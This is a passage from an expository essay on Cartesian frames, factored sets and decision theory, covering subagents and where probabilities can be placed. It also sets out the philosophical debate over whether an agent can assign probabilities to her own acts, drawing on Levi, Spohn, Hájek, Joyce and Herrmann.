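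In the other order, externalizing rain does nothing to her frame, because rain already belongs to the environment. Internalizing it then lets her choose whether it rains. Like Savage's rectangular field, internalizing can give an agent options that no real person has, so the modeller has to judge whether the larger agent makes sense.

### Agents inside other agents

Garrabrant and colleagues use these operations to define two kinds of subagent. An additive subagent has the same columns as the larger agent but fewer options, as after a commitment. A multiplicative subagent is like one member of a team. Formally, there are sets X, Y and Z and a function f from triples (x, y, z) to worlds such that

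- the larger agent's frame is equivalent to one with options X × Y and columns Z;
- the subagent's frame is equivalent to one with options X and columns Y × Z.

In both frames, the cell for x, y and z contains f(x, y, z). For Alice, X contains her two choices, Y contains Bob's two choices and Z has a single element. The four-option Alice is also a multiplicative subagent of the pair. Combining her four plans with Bob's two choices gives eight options but only four distinct rows.

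In general, C is a subagent of D if C's agent is playing a game whose possible results are D's options. In Alice's case, the game is the table of her choices against Bob's, and each cell contains one of the pair's four options. Pairing each of the game's columns with each of D's columns must then give a frame equivalent to C.

*Cartesian Frames Definitions* gives an equivalent version, in which for every column e of C there must be a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D such that h(f) = e. Alice needs two morphisms, one for each column. For the column where Bob presses, g maps "press" to "both press" and "don't press" to "only Bob presses". For the column where he doesn't, g maps "press" to "only Alice presses" and "don't press" to "neither presses".

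This definition avoids the odd result that the highway-only driver is at least as strong as the two-road driver. The two-road driver is not a subagent of the highway-only driver, because the seaside road leads to 1 in the rain and the highway never leads to 1, so no morphism reaches the rain column. The highway-only driver is still a subagent of the two-road driver.

By the decomposition theorem in *Cartesian Frames*, C is a subagent of D exactly when some frame is an additive subagent of D and has C as a multiplicative subagent. We can therefore get from any agent to any of its subagents by having the agent make a commitment and then moving part of its remaining choice into the environment.

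Suppose a third person, Charlie, also has a button. Together the three have eight options and one column. If they commit to Charlie not pressing, four options remain, and moving Bob's choice into the environment then gives Alice's two-option table. Alice is a subagent of the trio, but not an additive one, because committing alone would leave one column. She is not a multiplicative subagent either, because externalizing alone would keep all eight worlds in the table. The general proof works the same way. The subagent's game may never produce some of D's options, so D first commits to the options it does produce, and the game then covers everything that remains.

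Putting subagents back together can be harder than separating them. In Shah's version of the example, the worlds record only whether anyone pressed the button. Alice can ensure that someone presses it but can't prevent it, and Bob's frame is identical to hers. Their frames don't determine the frame of the pair. In Alice's frame, the other person who might press could be Bob or Charlie, so we can't tell whether the pair's environment should be able to press the button too. This problem disappears if the worlds record who pressed.

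Garrabrant and colleagues expect subagents to help with questions about groups. Philosophers have debated whether rational individuals can form an irrational group, and whether irrational individuals can form a rational one. Some of them count a group as rational if all its members succeed, so the group has no choices of its own. A frame for the group gives it options, so one can judge it by the same standard as its members, such as whether it maximises expected utility. Suppose Alice and Bob both value a world at 1 if exactly one of them presses and at 0 otherwise. As a single agent, the pair can guarantee 1. If Alice can't see Bob's choice and thinks he is as likely to press as not, both of her options have an expected utility of 0.5, so neither would be irrational.

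This also differs from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group preference. Its best-known result, Kenneth Arrow's theorem, concerns people who all rank the same alternatives, whereas in a frame the pair has options that neither member has alone.

### One game of chess

A frame has no built-in notion of time, but its options can be complete strategies and its worlds can be complete records of a game. Shah uses chess to explain how such a frame can represent the order of events. Alice plays white, and she has seen Bob's reply to her opening move when she chooses her second. But his reply isn't observable in her frame, because each of her options covers the whole game, including the opening move, which can't depend on his reply. If we externalize her opening move, his reply becomes observable, and she no longer controls the opening.

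To keep the numbers small, suppose each player considers only two moves at a time and we stop after Alice's second move. Alice has two openings, and for each she has four ways to make her second move depend on Bob's reply, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 options. The columns are Bob's four strategies, each a choice of reply to each opening.

After we externalize the opening, each column amounts to an opening and a reply, so there are again four. Each of Alice's options now specifies a second move for each of the four columns, which gives 2⁴ = 16 options. She has more options although she has lost control of the opening, because she now needs a plan for openings she would not have chosen.

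Shah describes externalizing one more move at a time, which gives a series of frames, each a subagent of the one before. Alice controls less and observes more as the game goes on. The past moves stay in the frame as part of its environment.

One could instead have Alice commit to the opening she played and assume the reply that Bob made. This is closer to the theories of Savage and Jeffrey, in which a person learns by setting aside possibilities that turn out to be false. Garrabrant and colleagues also suggest using commitments to represent one agent at different times, with the later agent as a subagent of the earlier one.

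We could also tell from the tables that Alice's opening came before Bob's reply, even if nobody had told us the order of play. Her opening is observable in Bob's original frame, because he has a strategy for every way of responding to it, but his reply isn't observable in hers. To infer the order, we would first need to know which sets of worlds correspond to "Alice's opening" and "Bob's reply".

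### Whether this helps an embedded agent

Suppose Alice and Bob are Demski and Garrabrant's two robots with identical code. If they choose together, the right frame has the options "both press" and "neither presses" and a single column. If they choose separately, the right frame for Alice is her two-option table. Both frames are subagents of the pair's frame, the first obtained by a commitment and the second by moving Bob's choice into the environment. Someone who thinks the robots choose together and someone who thinks they choose separately can express their disagreement as two operations on the same table. The operations don't determine who is right, but neither Savage's theory nor Jeffrey's provides them.

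Shah thinks this is the main attraction of the theory. He writes that AI safety researchers had long discussed where to draw the line around an agent but had no good formal way to compare the options. He says he could reconstruct the arguments for many of the theorems without reading most of the proofs, though he left the general definition of a subagent out of his summary because he found it too unintuitive.

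Emmy, the embedded agent, has no sharp boundary with her environment, but every frame has one. Comparing frames may be enough for a modeller who wants to know how much a conclusion depends on where she draws that boundary. But no frame represents an agent whose boundary is vague or changes because of the agent's own actions.

Frames also assume free choice. Shah points out that one can't apply them directly to deterministic physical laws, because they describe what agency looks like from the inside. Suppose the laws of physics and the state of the world this morning together determine that Alice will press. Then she presses in every world compatible with both, so her second row would have to contain worlds that they rule out. To keep both rows, the modeller has to ignore or change some of the facts that determine her choice.

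The theory also doesn't identify agents. Shah's example of the atmosphere "choosing" whether to trap sunlight satisfies the definition of a frame, though he picked it because the atmosphere isn't an agent. He warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

Emmy is also smaller than her world and can't think about everything. A frame gives an agent all its options at once and doesn't represent the effort of finding or comparing them. Externalizing makes this worse. If a partition has ten parts with ten options each, the new agent has ten billion options, as many as Savage's acts for ten states and ten consequences. Garrabrant considers it a major open problem to extend frames to agents who are uncertain about the results of calculations they haven't finished.

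### Factored sets

After Cartesian frames, Garrabrant developed a theory of finite factored sets. A factorization of a finite set is a collection of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one element. The set of four button worlds can be factored into whether Alice presses and whether Bob presses, since any pair of answers leaves exactly one world.

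In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant said that frames had left him dissatisfied. He had wanted to derive notions such as time instead of taking them as basic, but a frame still takes its evaluation function as basic, and he thought that this function should be derived too. The function can be described as a relation between option–column pairs and worlds that happens to give each pair exactly one world. The set of pairs also has its own structure, since one can imagine changing the option while holding the column fixed, or the reverse. Trying to explain that structure led him to orthogonality, a counterpart of independence that doesn't require probabilities.

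Garrabrant was also trying to avoid loops, such as when a player's prediction of how a game will go influences her move, and her move influences how the game goes. He told Filan that many such loops seem to come from treating a prediction and the event it predicts as the same thing, when the prediction is a coarser description of the event. He hoped that a theory combining time with levels of description could avoid them.

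Garrabrant expected to carry over much of the theory of frames, including subagents. In the new version, C is a subagent of D if D screens C off from the world, meaning that once we know what D does, we learn nothing more about the world from what C does. His example is a team that affects the world only through its official decisions. Once we know those decisions, what one member said in the team's private discussions doesn't help us predict anything outside the team. Unlike the definition for frames, this one stays the same if we exchange the subagent and the world, and he conceded that it may have lost something.

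Filan suggested restricting what counts as an agent, which would remove the symmetry. Garrabrant saw no good reason to, because he was trying to avoid deciding what counts as an agent. But he said he was a little more confused about how to define agents in factored sets than he had been before he developed them.

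## Where probabilities can go: columns, worlds or the agent's own options

The theory of Cartesian frames does not yet use probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as future work, and say it would be useful to understand how a probability measure over environments interacts with the rest of the theory. Without one, the theory can't express the claim that an agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

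They have in mind probabilities on the columns, where Savage puts them. One could instead put them on the worlds, as Jeffrey does. Either choice soon raises the question of whether an agent should also have probabilities for its own options, which philosophers have argued about since the 1970s.

### Probabilities on the columns

Suppose the driver gives rain a probability of 0.2, cloud 0.3 and sun 0.5. The seaside road is worth 1 in the rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in the sun, so its expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.2. The highway is worth 5 in any weather, so she should take the seaside road. This is Savage's calculation, except that she supplies the probabilities directly instead of deriving them from a ranking of acts.

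Some operations on frames are easy to apply with these numbers. If she commits to a subset of her options, the probabilities stay the same. If she assumes that it won't rain, she drops the rain column and rescales the other two probabilities to 3/8 for cloud and 5/8 for sun, which makes the seaside road worth 6.25.

A morphism sends each column of the second frame to a column of the first. When columns have probabilities, morphisms need the extra condition that each column of the first frame has the total probability of the columns sent to it. The second frame's probabilities therefore determine the first's. An option in the first frame then has the same expected utility as its counterpart in the second, because the two lead to the same world in any pair of columns that the morphism matches.

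This explains the odd result that a driver who has only the highway is at least as strong as one who also has the seaside road. The morphism behind that result sends every kind of weather to cloud, so it preserves expected utility only if the two-road driver is certain of cloud. In that case, the seaside road is worth no more to her than the highway. If we allow only morphisms that respect each driver's probabilities, the result no longer holds for a two-road driver who thinks it might be sunny.

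Probabilities on the columns are harder to keep when the line between agent and environment moves. In the frame for Alice and Bob as a pair, Bob's choice belongs to the agent and the single column has a probability of 1. If we externalize his choice, "Bob presses" and "Bob doesn't press" become columns and need probabilities, which the pair's frame doesn't contain. In the other direction, if Alice thinks Bob has a 0.7 chance of pressing, internalizing his choice turns it into an option and discards the 0.7, and externalizing it again doesn't restore it. Column probabilities can therefore be kept through all four operations only if options can have probabilities too.

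### What the driver's choice reveals

Suppose an observer sees the driver take the seaside road and knows how much she values each result. Let r, c and s be her probabilities of rain, cloud and sun. The seaside road is worth 5 − 4r + 2s to her, so she prefers it to the highway exactly when s is more than 2r. The observer can infer only that she thinks sun is more than twice as probable as rain.

The probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 fit this, but so do 0.01, 0.96 and 0.03, which belong to someone who is nearly certain of cloud. He can't learn anything about cloud directly from the comparison, because the two roads lead to the same result when it is cloudy.

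Adding more roads wouldn't necessarily be enough to identify her probabilities. The country road is worth 6 in any weather, and she prefers the seaside road to it when s − 2r is more than 0.5. With the original probabilities, s − 2r is 0.1, so she ranks the country road first, the seaside road second and the highway last. Each new weatherproof road would narrow the range for s − 2r a little more. But even someone who knew that s − 2r was exactly 0.1 could not tell whether the probabilities were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 or 0.3, 0 and 0.7, because the seaside road is worth 5.2 under both.

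Savage's method of comparing bets would distinguish them. His 27 acts include one that gives the driver 7 in the rain and 1 otherwise, and another that gives her 7 in the sun and 1 otherwise. With enough coin tosses, such comparisons determine all three numbers. A frame with two rows contains no such bets.

How much this matters depends on how the modeller learns the driver's beliefs. If the modeller can ask her, or doesn't think beliefs have to be inferred from preferences, two rows are enough to work out what she should do. For anyone who thinks preferences are the only evidence of belief, a sparse frame leaves most of the driver's beliefs undetermined. Filling in the missing rows would determine them, but it would also bring back the impossible acts.

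### Probabilities on the worlds

Jeffrey would assign probabilities to propositions about the road as well as the weather. To do this with the driver's frame, let each world record both, so that there are six. Suppose that rain makes her melancholy, and that when she is melancholy she likes to drive by the sea. She might then have these probabilities:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
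| Highway | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The column totals are still 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the seaside road is worth 5.2 on Savage's calculation, as before. But given that she takes the seaside road, the probabilities of rain, cloud and sun are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so its desirability is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.6. The highway is worth 5 on either calculation. The seaside road is therefore better on Savage's calculation and the highway on Jeffrey's, although the choice of road has no effect on the weather. As in Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists would use the 5.2.

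For some utilities the two calculations agree by luck, as they do for the highway. They agree for every utility function only if the columns are probabilistically independent of the options. Suppose the utility is 1 in the world where she takes the seaside road in the rain and 0 in every other world. By Savage's calculation, the seaside road is then worth the probability of rain, and by Jeffrey's it is worth the probability of rain given that she takes the seaside road. The calculations agree only if these probabilities are equal, and the same argument applies to every other cell. Conversely, if learning which road she takes would never change her probabilities for the weather, the two formulas are the same.

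This argument works only if each world determines both the option and the column. The driver's original frame has only the worlds 1, 5 and 7, and the seaside row contains all three. The closest proposition to "she takes the seaside road" is therefore the set of all worlds, whose desirability is an average that includes the days when she takes the highway. If she took each road half the time whatever the weather, that desirability would be 5.1, halfway between the true values of the two roads.

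Probabilities on detailed worlds also contain more information than probabilities on columns. Summing a column gives the probability of that weather, and summing a row gives the probability that the driver takes that road, here 0.5 for each road. To fill in the table of six worlds, someone who starts with probabilities for the weather must also specify how likely the driver is to take each road and how her choice correlates with the weather.

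Stuart Armstrong connected frames to generalised models, which have all of these numbers. A generalised model consists of a set of features, a set of environments (the possible combinations of values for the features) and a probability Q on the environments. To get a frame, he uses three features, one each for the options, the columns and the worlds. Option a in column d leads to world w exactly when Q(a, d, w) is not 0. The driver's original frame has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 triples of a road, a kind of weather and a world, and Q is positive for six of them, such as (seaside road, rain, 1).

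Armstrong states that this gives a surjective functor from generalised models to frames, meaning that it respects morphisms and every frame comes from at least one model. Most frames come from many models. The construction uses only whether Q is zero, so the melancholy driver and a driver whose choice is independent of the weather have the same frame.

Zero probabilities can prevent a model from producing a frame, because Q must be positive for exactly one world in each combination of option and column. If Newcomb's predictor can't be wrong, for example, taking both boxes and finding the million has probability 0. With the columns "full" and "empty", that cell has no world in it, so there is no frame. Armstrong lists several drawbacks of his approach, including that improvements to Q are not integrated into the category theory, so the probabilities fit the framework less well than the table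 does.

### Can the driver predict her own choice?

Jeffrey's probabilities and Armstrong's Q both give the driver a probability for taking the seaside road. Many philosophers think she can't have one while she is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have such a probability. Alan Hájek disagrees, and at the end of a 2016 paper he wrote that he was highly confident, but not certain, that he would choose red wine over white for the glass he was about to have. Herrmann reviews the arguments on each side in the last chapter of his dissertation.

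Two of the arguments concern bets, and the first is Isaac Levi's. Suppose we ask the driver how probable it is that she will take the seaside road, and promise to pay her according to her answer, p. She gets 1 − (1 − p)² dollars if she takes that road and 1 − p² if she doesn't. With an ordinary event, such as rain, she would do best on average by reporting her real probability. But she controls which road she takes. If she reports 0.7 and takes the seaside road, she gets 91 cents. She gets a dollar if she reports 1 and takes the seaside road, or reports 0 and takes the highway. So she will take whichever road she prefers and report 1 or 0 accordingly. If her probabilities are whatever such bets reveal, she is always certain of what she will do.

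Wlodek Rabinowicz and Hájek reply that the bet changes what it is supposed to measure. Offering someone money to take a road makes her more likely to take it, so her response doesn't show how likely she was to take it before the offer. James Joyce replies that Levi has shown only that she is certain once she has finished deliberating, which nobody disputes.

Spohn argues that no betting odds could correspond to a probability for one's own act. Suppose the driver's utilities are in dollars, and she values the seaside road at 5.2 and the highway at 5. If someone offers her a bet that she will take the highway, she will accept it and take the highway whenever the net gain is more than 20 cents. She would pay $1 for a bet that returns $1.30 and $100 for one that returns $100.30, because each gains her 30 cents, even though the ratio of cost to return is about 0.77 for the first and 0.997 for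 the second.

Like Levi's argument, this argument fails if we don't identify probabilities with betting odds. Rabinowicz and Hájek add that it proves too much, because it applies equally to a road she will choose next month, and people who deny that she can predict her current choice usually allow that she can predict future ones.

Spohn also argues that probabilities for acts have no use, because the driver will take the road she likes best, however probable it is that she will take it. This is right in Savage's theory. In Jeffrey's theory, the probability of an act is the denominator in the formula for its value, but Herrmann concedes that this is a rather underwhelming role, because the value is the same whatever that probability is.

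In causal decision theory, though, act probabilities can make a difference. Suppose the melancholy driver has a probability p of taking the seaside road, and her probabilities for the weather given each road stay as they were. Her overall probability of rain is then 0.3p + 0.1(1 − p), which rises with p, and the expected utility of the seaside road is 5.8 − 1.2p. This is more than the highway's 5 only if p is below two thirds, so whichever road she is sure she will take, the other looks better. Hájek cites Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, which is designed for cases of this kind, as a theory that uses act probabilities. In this model the agent adjusts the probabilities of her acts as she thinks, and a driver who kept shifting towards the road that looked better would tend towards a p of two thirds.

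Rabinowicz suggests a more modest use for act probabilities, since someone may reasonably spend less time thinking about options she is unlikely to take. Joyce thinks we need act probabilities to say what it is for an agent to regard an act as under her control. On his account, she does so if she believes that deciding on the act would cause her to do it, and he argues that she can't have the probabilities this belief involves without also having a probability for the act.

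### Levi's argument from rational choice

Herrmann thinks a different argument of Levi's is the strongest on that side. It assumes that a principle of rational choice should sometimes rule out something the agent could do. Suppose the driver can assign probabilities to her own acts, has worked out that the seaside road is worth 5.2 and the highway 5, and is certain she will choose rationally. She must then give the highway a probability of 0. According to Levi, she can't regard an act as available if she is certain she won't do it. Taking the seaside road is then the only act available to her, so the instruction to choose rationally rules out nothing.

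Frederic Schick showed that an agent can foresee her own choice without believing she is rational, as long as she knows her rule for choosing, whatever it is, and can tell how it will apply. Skyrms and Jeffrey both noticed the difficulty this creates. Skyrms described decision theory as walking a tightrope, because an agent who knows too much about herself already knows what she will do and has no decision to make.

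Joyce denies that certainty alone removes an option. If the driver is certain that a landslide has closed the coast road, she can stop considering it. But if her only evidence that she won't take it is her decision not to, she could change her mind, and then the evidence would change too. Hájek says more bluntly that someone who is certain he will choose the red wine can still choose the white.

Herrmann isn't satisfied with this reply. The driver gives probability 0 to changing her mind, so Joyce and Hájek credit her with a power she is certain she won't use. He also doesn't accept Levi's conclusion that she can't have act probabilities at all. He agrees with Levi that she has nothing left to decide once she has taken everything into account, but before then she may be unsure which road she will take because she may still learn something that changes her mind.

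### Richness and austerity

His objections to both sides come from two requirements that he thinks any model should meet if its agent sees herself as part of nature. Richness requires the model to represent all of the agent's reasoning, including her reasoning about herself, and to give her the same kinds of belief and desire about herself as about anything else. Austerity requires the model to leave out whatever she is certain is not the case. Both requirements depend on her beliefs, not on the actual laws of physics. For example, her model can include angels unless she is certain there are none.

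By this test, forbidding act probabilities fails richness, since it leaves the agent's own acts out of her beliefs. Joyce's and Hájek's views fail austerity. Spohn would accept the charge about richness. He deliberately leaves acts uncaused in the model, because he thinks an agent who looks at her choices only as events in the world will find no free will there.

According to Herrmann, Savage's theory fails both requirements, because its agent has no probabilities for her acts and must rank some acts she considers impossible. Jeffrey's theory fails only the richness requirement, because it takes the agent's options as given.

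We can apply the same test to Cartesian frames, though this goes beyond anything Herrmann argues. How rich they are depends on where the modeller puts the probabilities. If only the columns have probabilities, the driver has beliefs about the weather but not about the road, as in Savage's theory. If worlds that record the road have probabilities, she has beliefs about both, and the modeller could add worlds that differ in what she believes or wants. But her options are still a given set, as in Jeffrey's theory.

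Frames are much more austere than Savage's theory, since the driver's table can have two rows instead of 27. They are less austere than Jeffrey's, because every cell must contain a world, even one the agent thinks impossible. The modeller can often avoid including such worlds by choosing the columns carefully, as with the single column "always right" for a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem. But operations on the frame can reintroduce impossibilities. For example, internalizing the weather gives the driver options that she knows she doesn't have.

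Choosing other columns doesn't help with an option that the agent is certain she won't take. If the driver has settled on the highway, she considers every world in the seaside row impossible, and an austere model would remove that row, leaving only one. By the definitions of control and observation, she would then control nothing and observe everything, like the bystander with a single option. A frame avoids this by keeping both rows whatever she believes about herself. This helps a modeller who wants to know what would have happened on the other road, but it means siding with Joyce and Hájek against austerity. Frames assume an agent who can choose freely, and Herrmann's agent no longer can at the end of deliberation.

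### Control without a list of options

Herrmann replaces the given list of options with a test he calls desirability tracking, based on his idea that an agent's probabilities for the things she controls follow their desirabilities. The test applies to a partition, such as "I take the seaside road" and "I take the highway", and depends on what the agent expects to do if she learns various things before she acts. Herrmann distinguishes a proposition E from L(E), the event that the agent learns E and nothing more, because E might be true without her finding out.

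In the version for complete control, a partition passes if, for each member A, there is some E that she might learn such that

- given E, A is more desirable than any other member of the partition;
- P(A | L(E)) = 1, so that if she learns E she is certain to make A true.

She must also be unable to learn anything that makes one member the most desirable without making it certain. E can be trivial, and L(E) is then the event that she learns nothing.

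His own example is the Titan Hyperion, who is wondering whether to fight Apollo and may find out from a prophet whether Apollo's sister will join in. A more everyday example is the driver whose choice of road has nothing to do with her mood, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the weather. Before leaving, she will try to get a radio forecast, which she trusts completely but which covers only whether it will rain. The radio works half the time. If she hears that it will rain, the highway is worth 5 and the seaside road 1, so she will take the highway. If she hears that it won't, or hears nothing, she will take the seaside road.

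The partition passes the test. For the highway, E is "it will rain". For the seaside road, E is trivial, because she takes that road by default. Her probability of taking the highway is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, the probability that it will rain and she finds out. So she has a probability for each act, which comes from her uncertainty about what she will learn, and she doesn't need a power to do something she is certain she won't do.

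Much of what people try to do is only partly up to them. Herrmann has a weaker condition for such cases, modelled on Jeffrey's account of trying. Learning E only has to make A more probable than E alone does, so that P(A | L(E)) is greater than P(A | E). Suppose the student may find out that the exam counts towards his degree. If it counts, his chance of passing might be 0.5 on average, including the cases where he doesn't know. If he knows, it might be 0.7, because he will work harder. Comparing the two separates the effect of his knowing from any effect of the fact itself, such as stricter marking when an exam counts.

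If he might also learn something that would make him want to fail, and would make failing more likely in the same way, he has some control over whether he passes. In his frame he has no control, because passing is neither ensurable nor preventable. Control in a frame requires a guarantee, whereas this test allows control to come in degrees. When a partition has more than two members, Herrmann adds that learning E must not raise the probability of any of the others. Otherwise the best outcome could become slightly more likely while the worst became much more likely at the expense of one in between.

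The test can also give an agent less control than her frame does. If the driver has no radio and is sure that nothing will change her mind, she is certain that she will take the seaside road. Under the test, the highway is then no longer an option, so she is not choosing between roads. Herrmann accepts this and allows that on his account people may be what Levi calls rational automata, which can predict their own choices. He thinks this may be a drawback we have to accept if we see ourselves as part of nature. Someone who believes that she could still turn onto the highway will find it hard to accept.

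Newcomb's problem shows a different difficulty. Suppose a player who follows Jeffrey's rule, and so normally takes one box, thinks she might learn that the million is stolen and would get her arrested. If she learned this, she would prefer the opaque box to be empty, and she would take both boxes because doing so is a sign that it is empty. Her choice therefore depends on how desirable a full box is, and the predictor's guess is correlated with her choice. The partition into "full" and "empty" thus seems to pass the weaker test, so she counts as partly controlling something that happened before she chose. A player who always takes both boxes would not count as controlling it, because nothing she learned would change her choice.

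Herrmann considers two ways to strengthen the conditions in case they are not enough for control. The first, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, would require the agent to regard her acts as probabilistically independent of everything in the past. This would rule out control over the contents of the box, but Herrmann considers it far too restrictive. The second would replace conditional probability with the kind of causal probability that Joyce uses. He finds this more attractive and suggests that it could use imaging, but he leaves the details for later work. It would also give the player no control over the box, but it would put causal judgements back into a test that was meant to need only beliefs and desires.

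If the test works, it could supply some of what we otherwise have to assume when setting up a frame. The members of a partition that passes it are the things an agent takes to be up to her, and they could serve as the rows of a table. Plans are harder to handle this way. If an agent can see the weather before deciding whether to take her umbrella, the rows for her plans overlap, and members of a partition can't. Her four rows would have to come from two separate partitions, one about whether she has an umbrella and one about whether it matches the weather.

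The columns are harder to recover. Each one specifies a result for every row, including the rows the agent doesn't choose. As in Newcomb's problem, her probabilities for what will actually happen don't determine those results. Building a whole frame from her own attitudes would require adding beliefs about what would have happened if she had chosen differently, and Herrmann's austerity requirement is meant to exclude such beliefs.
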